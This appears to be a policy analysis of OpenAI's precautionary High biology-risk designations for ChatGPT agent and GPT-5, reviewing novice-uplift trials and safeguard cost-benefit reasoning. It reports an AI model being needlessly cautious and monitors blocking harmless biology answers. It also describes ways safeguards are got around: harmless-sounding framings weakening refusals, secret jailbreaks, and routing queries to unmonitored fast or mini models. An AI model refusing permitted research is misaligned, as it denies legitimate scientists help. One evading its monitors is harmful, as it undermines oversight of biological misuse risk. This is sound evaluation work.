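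The same caveat still applies to the virology test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe SecureBio's move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities."

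More realistic tasks do not entirely remove the problem. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record on the DNA screening task, getting past a commercial screening algorithm in most attempts. But SecureBio noted that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use.

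## Did the models help novices?

OpenAI ran one study in which novices used ChatGPT agent, and the agent made little difference to their average scores. However, the agent's safeguards were on, so the study can't show how much the agent could have helped without them. Other researchers have since found that AI models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but gave them only a small and uncertain benefit in the laboratory.

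### OpenAI's quiz study

OpenAI first tried its method on experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not in biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with search engines and other resources but no language model. One quiz was about producing a toxin and the other was about producing a bacterium, and each had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

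OpenAI published the average scores, the group sizes and a p-value for each quiz. The effect sizes in the fourth column are this report's estimates, calculated from those figures by treating the groups as independent.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Approximate effect size, d (95% interval) | OpenAI's p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.68) | 0.95 |
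| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.41) | 0.99 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The standard deviation can be calculated from the published 95% intervals, which extend about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. For the toxin quiz, this gives standard deviations of about 14 points without the agent and 28 points with it, or 22.7 when combined. Dividing the 5.8-point difference between the averages by 22.7 gives a Cohen's d of about 0.26.

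Usually, a p-value tests whether there was any effect at all, and a value near 1 would suggest that the agent did nothing. OpenAI tested something else, which was whether the effect was larger than d = 0.6. That would be an improvement of about 14 points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the bacterium quiz. If the true effect were exactly 0.6, 95% of studies like this one would find a bigger improvement on the toxin quiz than OpenAI did. Only about 5% would find one as small, so the result is some evidence against a large effect. The evidence is stronger for the bacterium quiz, where the figure is about 1%. (Running OpenAI's test on the recovered effect sizes gives p-values of 0.94 and just over 0.99, so the estimates are probably close.)

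A moderate effect is still possible. On the toxin quiz, the interval includes both a slight disadvantage from using the agent and a benefit a little above OpenAI's benchmark. A one-sided test of whether the agent helped at all would give a p-value of about 0.12, which is inconclusive. The study was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably, since a study of this size would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about 40% of the time.

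An average can also hide large gains for a few people, who matter most if the concern is that someone will make a weapon. Scores on the toxin quiz varied twice as much with the agent as without it. Perhaps the agent helped some people a lot and hindered others, but the bacterium quiz showed no such difference in variation.

### What the quizzes can show about the threshold

The participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, with its refusals and monitors in place. The study doesn't show whether their scores stayed low because the safeguards withheld useful help, because the model couldn't help much, or because novices didn't know how to use it. Testing the model against the High threshold would have required giving participants the helpful-only version.

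The study is mainly evidence about the safeguards, and OpenAI reports it among its safeguard tests. OpenAI calls the quizzes an imperfect proxy for real conditions but says they give "some additional reassurance" that novices can't readily get dangerous help. Later in the system card, OpenAI makes a stronger claim. It says the risk that users could gather dangerous information a little at a time, over many sessions, is low because "novices were unable to gain significant uplift."

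The quizzes don't support that conclusion well. OpenAI had ruled out only a large effect, and each participant had one hour with the agent to answer the questions. According to OpenAI, someone trying to cause severe harm would have to question the model for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz is weak evidence of what a person could piece together in that time.

The participants may also have known less than the novices in OpenAI's definition, who have a basic *relevant* technical background. A contractor trained in engineering might not meet that definition.

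### What seven experts thought

OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists, not novices, spend three to five hours each trying potentially dangerous biological tasks with the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They then filled out a survey about how well it performed and how much they thought it would help people with different levels of experience.

On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. The agent did best on questions about laboratory procedures, troubleshooting and specialist knowledge, where its answers approached those of an expert. It did worse at carrying out tasks itself, such as operating biological design software, partly because it sometimes malfunctioned or gave incomplete responses.

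The experts thought the agent would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience and judgment, such as graduate students and researchers moving from another field. For them, it might reduce days of research to minutes. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and the judgment to notice when the agent was wrong. Some of its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were more concerned about a resourceful novice who kept going despite such setbacks.

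This comes closer to testing the High threshold, because the experts saw what the model could do without refusing. But they were predicting how novices would fare, and experts can easily misjudge that. They may immediately spot an error that a beginner would follow for weeks, or assume that beginners will struggle with something they can manage. Both happened when researchers had novices do laboratory work.

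### Three studies with a comparison group

Three later studies compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, a condition that approximates OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues asked people to solve biology problems on a computer for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions and published the result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

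| Study | Task | Main result, AI compared with internet only (95% interval) | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | o3 and others from mid-2025; GPT-5 for the last 12 of 39 sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based problems | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63 to 6.87) | o3 and others from the first half of 2025 |
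| UK AISI, non-experts | Writing a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) | Frontier models, not named |

Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds means about 34% succeed with AI, or 3.4 times as many.

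### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half were studying biological subjects, so many fit OpenAI's description of a novice. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025.

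The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, in how to use AI models. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Three of them made up the core of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

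Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in the AI group, with a rough 95% interval of −9 to +6 points for the difference (AI minus internet). The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but it can't rule out a benefit of several percentage points.

A trial of this size also could not detect the much smaller effects that might matter for a rare catastrophe. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

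Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more people to complete the core tasks, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate forecasting) predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measures mostly favored AI:

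- In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished about six days sooner.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).
- A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after the trial, having seen how few people had finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organization that ran the trial,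 describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the result and had seen each other's forecasts. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely. The upper end of the 2025 trial's interval was well below that threshold, at 2.62 times.

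The models in the trial had no safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial is a better guide to what the models could do than OpenAI's quizzes were. But it mostly tested o3 and its competitors. GPT-5 was available only from day 28, and Hong and colleagues don't list ChatGPT agent among the models. Since gpt-5-thinking and ChatGPT agent scored close to o3 on most written tests, the result probably applies to them too, though ChatGPT agent's better literature searches might have helped with planning.

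The conditions also differed from those of a real attack, in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and had no help from other people. Righetti wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

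### Why AI didn't help more in the laboratory

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which was supposed to be the task that most needed a teacher. This result supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that biosecurity researchers have exaggerated the importance of tacit knowledge.

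Another explanation is that the novices used AI badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Righetti suspects that participants were slow to learn how to use the models well, but thinks more data is needed to know whether images would have helped.

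The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the DNA assembly task more closely, using the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how. This is purely a planning problem, so a language model should have been able to help.

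According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them completed the task, which implies a 21% success rate for the hands-on part. But many had also requested several extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

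The 41% probably overestimates how many people overall would succeed, because people who plan well may also be better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose the wrong pieces would have succeeded with the right ones. The reanalysis covers one task and doesn't show that better advice would have put the AI group ahead overall. But it undermines the idea that hands-on skill alone explains the result, and bad advice is a problem that better models can fix.

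### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on problems that needed no laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people who could program worked on longer design and coding tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

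Zhang and colleagues estimated that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on human pathogens, but not on molecular biology.

Novices with AI usually did worse than the models did alone, though. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2%. The models helped them a lot, but they missed much of what the models could offer because they asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers. High scores for a model working alone, like those of ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice.

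AI made no clear difference on one task, an expert-level virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The result is hard to interpret because they also left out a required part of the instructions by mistake, and the models sometimes refused to help.

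About 90% of the participants with AI indicated no difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. But participants who mentioned no difficulty had not necessarily got past a strong safeguard, and they mainly used o3 and other models from before ChatGPT agent. The figure therefore provides little evidence about the stricter protections that OpenAI introduced with the High designation.

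UK AISI had non-experts write instructions for recovering a virus, a task that falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing instructions that were scored as feasible. UK AISI checked its scoring method by testing selected protocols in a laboratory, but this doesn't mean that the non-experts could have carried out their instructions themselves.

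Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute also found in internal studies that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without a comparison group, this result doesn't measure uplift, because some of those novices might have succeeded without AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five people completed all the core tasks without it.

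The computer-based and laboratory results are compatible, because a large improvement at one step may add little when someone has to complete every step. Mid-2025 models helped novices find information and write plans, but one wrong choice in the laboratory could ruin weeks of work. The evidence is consistent with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 giving novices a modest benefit, but no one has shown that either model enabled a novice to complete the whole process.

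### Models released since 2025

The laboratory result may not apply to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants and handled poorly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift.

In April 2026, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the filter that normally blocks biological content. It ran its written tests, and three of its scientists questioned the model for about 22 hours in total. The model's answers covered dangerous topics in general terms but usually left out practical details. SecureBio thought this probably limited the help a novice could get. Experienced people might gain more, because they could use the model to choose a research direction or find the most important obstacles, and supply the practical details themselves.

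A harmless-sounding explanation for a request could sometimes weaken the refusals, and some refusals still included part of the answer. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals. It also tested no novices, so its view of novice uplift is an expert judgment, like that of OpenAI's seven specialists in 2025.

Trials with novices are much slower than this kind of assessment. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still accurate. The 2025 trial ended two weeks after GPT-5 came out, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February, seven months after OpenAI had to decide how to treat ChatGPT agent.

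## Why act before the threshold was confirmed?

OpenAI gave a different reason for each designation. It treated ChatGPT agent as High because earlier models were already close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could have put this one over it. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to prepare the company for later, more capable versions. Either reason can justify stronger safeguards for a model that is probably still below High, as long as the safeguards work reasonably well and their drawbacks are much smaller than the harm they might prevent. OpenAI's decision in April to rate o3, a very similar model, below High is harder to explain.

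### "On the cusp" since February

OpenAI was describing its models as close to High by February 25, 2025, at the latest. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future" and was investing more in safeguards. Seven weeks later, it repeated the passage almost word for word for o3. The two warnings were not independent, because deep research ran on an early version of o3.

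| Release in 2025 | How OpenAI described its position | Designation in biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research (card dated February 25) | On the cusp of High | Medium |
| o3 (April 16) | On the cusp of High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (July 17) | A small improvement on models already on the cusp | Treated as High |
| gpt-5-thinking (August 7) | "Remains on the cusp" | Treated as High |

Under the first version of the framework, which still applied in February, OpenAI could not deploy a model that scored above Medium even with its protections in place. Under version 2, it can release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. This change probably made a precautionary designation easier to adopt.

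### How small steps add up

OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent showed an "incremental improvement" over its predecessors. The company believed that together "steps like these can move the model across" the threshold, even though each recent increase in capability might look minor on its own.

A company that acts only when its newest model is clearly more dangerous than the previous one might never act, even as the chance that it has crossed the threshold grows. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of being the one that crosses, if no earlier model has, and the tests are too imprecise to show when it happens. The chance that some model has crossed is 10% after one release, 27% after three and 41% after five (1 − 0.9⁵). OpenAI would still have no definitive evidence, because each model would look much like the previous one.

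The argument depends on capability rising at each step, and there was some evidence, though not much, that it rose with ChatGPT agent. The model's main gain over o3 was in searching the literature, which SecureBio thought gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious actor.

Barak, of OpenAI's technical staff, was more emphatic. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that he called the risk "very real" and argued that the view that models only provide information people could find by searching "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was. Barak said biology was a particular concern because materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on few people having the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. Without safeguards, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's.

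Even so, Barak wrote that OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also said the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. In the launch statement quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, OpenAI described this as "exercising caution and implementing the needed safeguards now."

Later studies of novices, whose results OpenAI did not have in July 2025, partly support Barak. Models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with tasks done at a computer, but much less clearly with laboratory work, so narrowing the knowledge gap may not have brought novices much closer to a weapon.

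### Preparing for later versions of GPT-5

OpenAI did not repeat the accumulation argument for GPT-5. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High capability, which suggests it thought the model had probably not crossed the threshold. It applied the designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates" that might make the model more capable. This reason would still hold if OpenAI learned that the August version was below High.

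OpenAI had some reason to think that running safeguards early would help improve them. In June, it wrote that running early protections on models like o3 had allowed it to significantly improve its technical systems and fix problems in its human review process. Tests before a launch can only approximate what millions of people will ask, so they give only a rough estimate of how many false alarms a filter will raise or how many cases reviewers will have to handle. The GPT-5 launch also extended the safeguards to outside developers for the first time.

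OpenAI expected to need that experience soon. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had said in June that some successors of o3 would reach High, and gpt-5-thinking was o3's direct successor. OpenAI considered gpt-5-thinking close enough to the threshold that it also ran the biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each question.

Preparing early also adds fairly little work if the safeguards will soon be necessary anyway. OpenAI notes in the framework that it can reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones. If a clearly High model had been six months away, acting in August would have meant running the safeguards for six extra months, but much of the work of building them would have been the same.

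However, OpenAI could have prepared for a High model by running the same filters on GPT-5 without labeling it High, as it had done with an earlier version of the filters on o3. The label added a formal obligation to document the safeguards and have the Safety Advisory Group judge whether they were sufficient. This let OpenAI practice the whole process with GPT-5, including the decision to release.

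### Why OpenAI would not wait for an attack

In its June warning, OpenAI had made the general case for acting early. The company did not consider it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It acknowledged that its assessments couldn't definitively predict misuse, but wanted to be proactive "given the stakes."

People could be harmed during the wait, and a period without attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1% a year without a High model and 3% a year with one. The chance of three years without an attack would be 97% without the model and 91% with it. Three years without an attack would therefore barely help distinguish the two cases, even if the model had tripled the risk.

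OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its framework. It treats past deployments as important evidence about existing risks, but says that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized." OpenAI also tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Unlike an outbreak, an unnecessary refusal can be corrected in the next update.

This is a good argument against waiting for an attack, but OpenAI could still have held ChatGPT agent back for better tests, such as laboratory studies of novices. In June it said it was investing in such studies, using harmless tasks. But Hong and colleagues did not publish their independent laboratory trial until February 2026, and its results were still open to disagreement. By releasing the model with safeguards while research continued, OpenAI avoided a long delay but had to rely on those safeguards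 in the meantime.

### Weighing the two possible mistakes

OpenAI could make either of two mistakes. It could release a High model with only ordinary protections, or it could impose stronger safeguards on a model that didn't need them. OpenAI did not publish a calculation, but the choice can be written in terms of four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the model is High.
- *H* is the expected harm from releasing a High model with ordinary protections.
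- *e* is the share of that harm that the stronger safeguards would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of the stronger safeguards.

| Choice | Cost if the model is below High | Cost if the model is High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary protections | 0 | *H* |
| Stronger safeguards | *C* | *C* + (1 − *e*)*H* |

The expected cost of ordinary protections is *pH*, and the expected cost of stronger safeguards is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. The stronger safeguards are therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*eH*). (This simplification assumes that a model below High poses no risk of severe harm.)

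*C* includes the safe exchanges that OpenAI's filters block, as well as the company's own spending. OpenAI accepted some of these errors so that the filters would catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. Its reasoning monitor is a second AI model that checks biology-related conversations. On a deliberately difficult test, about 35% of the content the monitor flagged was outside the categories it was meant to catch. The figure for ordinary conversations could be very different. Red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious.

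The safeguards burden legitimate researchers, who get vague answers or none about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Users also lose some privacy, because automated systems scan every conversation with the agent and people may review suspicious ones. Safeguards can also delay a release. Since the same biological knowledge can help scientists develop vaccines and drugs, unnecessary restrictions could lead to deaths.

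Suppose these costs come to $20 million a year and an attack would cause $200 billion in damage, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The table shows the probability of High capability at which the safeguards would break even. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Extra chance of an attack per year from a High model | Expected harm per year (*H*) | Break-even *p* if safeguards prevent all of it | If they prevent 80% | If they prevent 10% |
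| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | 1% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | 10% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | 100% | Never | Never |

In the first row, OpenAI could be 95% sure that a model was below High and still be right to add safeguards that prevented 80% of the harm. In the last row, imperfect safeguards would not be worth adding even if the model were certainly High.

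The argument needs an estimate of how much a High model would increase the risk, as well as the possibility that the model is High. The framework associates High capability with a significant increase in attacks, so the last row probably doesn't describe OpenAI's view. But without a number for "significant," outsiders can't check the result, even if they agree with the form of the argument.

The readiness argument adds another benefit, which is practice for later models. If that benefit is larger than *C*, the safeguards are worthwhile even if *p* is zero, so OpenAI's reason for designating GPT-5 depends much less on the model's test results than its reason for designating ChatGPT agent does.

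### How well the safeguards have to work

Judging by the table, safeguards can be far from perfect and still be worth having. If they prevent 80% of the harm instead of all of it, the break-even probability in the middle row rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Yet Heidecke told Axios that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough.

These positions are compatible because adding safeguards and releasing the model are separate decisions. If *p* is 20%, *H* is $2 billion a year and the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, they reduce the expected harm from $400 million to $80 million a year, which easily justifies a cost of $20 million. But the remaining $80 million is a reason not to release the model unless the benefits are greater. If the safeguards prevented 99.9% of the harm, only $400,000 would remain.

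The case for precaution therefore supports the safeguards more strongly than it supports the release. When Barak wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations would have been deeply irresponsible, he was comparing a release without them to a release with them. To justify releasing it at all, OpenAI also had to show that the remaining risk was small enough.

That is difficult because the safeguards have to work against the few people who keep trying, and blocking typical requests may not show that they do. OpenAI acknowledged that someone could find an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. It considered the risk sufficiently low because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who try may lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of publicly discovered ones and respond. An attacker who kept a jailbreak secret would avoid that response, though account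 monitoring might still catch them.

The safeguards also prevent less harm if an attacker can switch to another company's model. This was a realistic concern in August 2025, when Grok 4 scored close to gpt-5-thinking on most of SecureBio's tests. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

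### Why did OpenAI release o3 below High?

If a modest probability of crossing the threshold was enough to justify a designation, o3 seems to have qualified too. OpenAI had already said its models were on the cusp, and AI Lab Watch found that ChatGPT agent performed similarly to o3 on dangerous-capability tests. The accumulation argument gives little reason to draw the line at ChatGPT agent. It would also have applied to the previous small step, so if anything it supports drawing the line earlier.

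The best reply is that the practical difference was smaller than the labels suggest. OpenAI filtered harmful material from o3's training data, trained it to refuse high-risk biological requests and deployed a reasoning monitor that could block its answers. About 1,000 hours of red teaming produced 309 unsafe conversations, and in OpenAI's simulation, the monitor missed four of them.

But the simulation didn't let attackers change their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring to deal with that. o3 had some of the same safeguards, but OpenAI had not made the same case that they were sufficient. Because o3 was below High, OpenAI did not have to make that case or write a Safeguards Report.

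By July, OpenAI had also improved its protections and worked with outside specialists to refine its account of how an attack might happen. In the terms used above, *e* had probably risen and the additional burden of a designation had fallen, so a lower *p* could justify one. That is a sensible reason to change a policy, but High is supposed to describe what a model can do. On this explanation, two similar models could get different labels largely because the company's defenses had improved.

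Readiness is a clearer reason to treat GPT-5 differently from o3. OpenAI was replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking and expected to keep updating the new model. Even if two models are equally capable, it makes sense to prepare more for the one that will improve.

But OpenAI already expected in April that its models would soon cross the threshold, so it could have used o3 to prepare. Perhaps its safeguards were not yet good enough to pass the required review, in which case designating o3 as High would have meant delaying its release or limiting access. In June, OpenAI described the protections on o3 as "initial versions," which fits this explanation, but it has not given this as the reason.

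### Can a precautionary label delay the answer?

A precautionary designation can reduce the incentive to find out whether a model is really High. Before July 2025, OpenAI could release a model without High safeguards only if it concluded that the model was below High. Once those safeguards were in place, confirming that a model was High would not have changed the main requirements for release.

The framework adds to this problem because it applies to new or updated releases that might plausibly reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report." Every new frontier model must still be tested, but a routine update to a model that OpenAI already treats as High may not need a new assessment against that threshold.

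If gpt-5-thinking was well below the High threshold, biologists were putting up with restrictions for little benefit beyond preparation, but if it was well above, a failure of the safeguards would have been much more dangerous than the phrase "on the cusp" suggests. In explaining the two designations, OpenAI did not mention any result that would lead it to confirm or withdraw them.

In its defense, OpenAI continued to measure its models' capabilities and added a new troubleshooting test for GPT-5. A model may also be outdated by the time a conclusive study of it is finished. Delaying safeguards against a capability is usually more dangerous than delaying its measurement.

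This justifies applying the safeguards first and continuing to investigate, but not leaving the question open indefinitely. OpenAI could have set a date to review each designation, or stated in advance what result from a study of novices would change its mind. Such conditions would be useful to other developers too, since *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that they also designate models without definitive evidence.

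## Which GPT-5 models and successors were treated as High?

In August 2025, OpenAI explicitly treated only gpt-5-thinking as High, including in its more powerful "pro" setting. A smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got the same biological safeguards without an explicit rating. The fast models that answered most questions in ChatGPT apparently did not get those safeguards. OpenAI began treating fast models as High in May 2026, and in July it did the same for the whole GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest model. It has not rated any of these models Critical in biology.

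### The family at launch

GPT-5 consisted of five models, plus the pro setting of gpt-5-thinking.

| Model | Predecessor | Where people could use it | What OpenAI stated about biology | What it left to inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT and API | Treated as High | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | ChatGPT | Treated as High | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | ChatGPT and API | Same biology training, monitoring and account enforcement as gpt-5-thinking | Whether it counted as High |
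| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | API | No biology monitoring listed | That it was outside the designation |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT | No biology monitoring listed | That it was outside the designation |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT | No biology monitoring listed | That it was outside the designation |

OpenAI never wrote that the last three models were below High. In one passage it said it was treating "this launch" as High, which could mean the whole family. Elsewhere it referred only to the release of gpt-5-thinking, and it said its monitoring covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, without mentioning the others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) supports the narrower reading. "Instant" is OpenAI's later name for its fast models, and the card describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of them that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity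 and biology.

OpenAI did not explain why it gave the mini model the full safeguards, but there were good reasons to. On the hardest part of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI reported scores of 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking, 40.3% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 25.5% for gpt-5-main. If the models' biology capabilities followed the same pattern, the mini model was much closer to the full reasoning model than to gpt-5-main, the fast model. Also, without safeguards on gpt-5-thinking-mini, a user could have escaped the monitors by reaching the usage limit at which ChatGPT switched to mini models.

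### How the router affected the safeguards

According to OpenAI, the router chose between ChatGPT's fast and reasoning models based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this." OpenAI did not list biological risk among these factors. The router's choice about speed and quality therefore also determined whether the biology monitors checked the answer.

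Suppose a student asks why a harmless virus she is growing in the laboratory keeps dying out. The protections depend on the route her question takes:

- **gpt-5-main:** The router might choose this model if the question looks simple. OpenAI trained every GPT-5 model to give as much help as its safety policy allows, which may mean a general answer without practical details. But it listed no biology monitor to catch an answer that went too far.
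- **gpt-5-thinking:** OpenAI trained this model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help with dual-use biology. Monitors check both the question and the answer, and OpenAI scans the conversation for signs of misuse that could lead to a ban. The pro setting has the same protections.
- **A mini model:** If she has reached her usage limit, gpt-5-thinking-mini still has the full protections. gpt-5-main-mini has only the general safety training.
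- **Another company's app:** The developer chooses a model directly through the API. gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini come with the monitors, and OpenAI may hold back an answer to a flagged user until it has been checked. OpenAI listed no biology monitors for gpt-5-thinking-nano.

The router probably sent many of the most worrying questions to the monitored models, because questions about troubleshooting a difficult experiment are complex. But OpenAI did not say how often that happened. It also kept retraining the router, so a question that went to gpt-5-thinking one month could go to gpt-5-main the next, even if neither model had changed.

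OpenAI planned to combine the models into one "in the near future." A single model would remove this problem, since the same safeguards would apply to every question.

### Was it reasonable to split the family?

OpenAI did not publish its reasons for the split, but its framework ties safeguards to capability, and the fast models were weaker on difficult problems. One of them, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If gpt-5-main was no more useful to an attacker than GPT-4o, OpenAI had little reason to restrict it more.

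Covering the fast models would also have cost more and blocked more harmless answers, because they handled most of ChatGPT's traffic. Suppose gpt-5-main answers 800 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions, gpt-5-thinking answers the other 200, and the monitors wrongly block 1% of the answers they check. Monitoring both models would block ten harmless answers, compared with two if only gpt-5-thinking were monitored. The checks could also slow down a model whose main advantage is speed.

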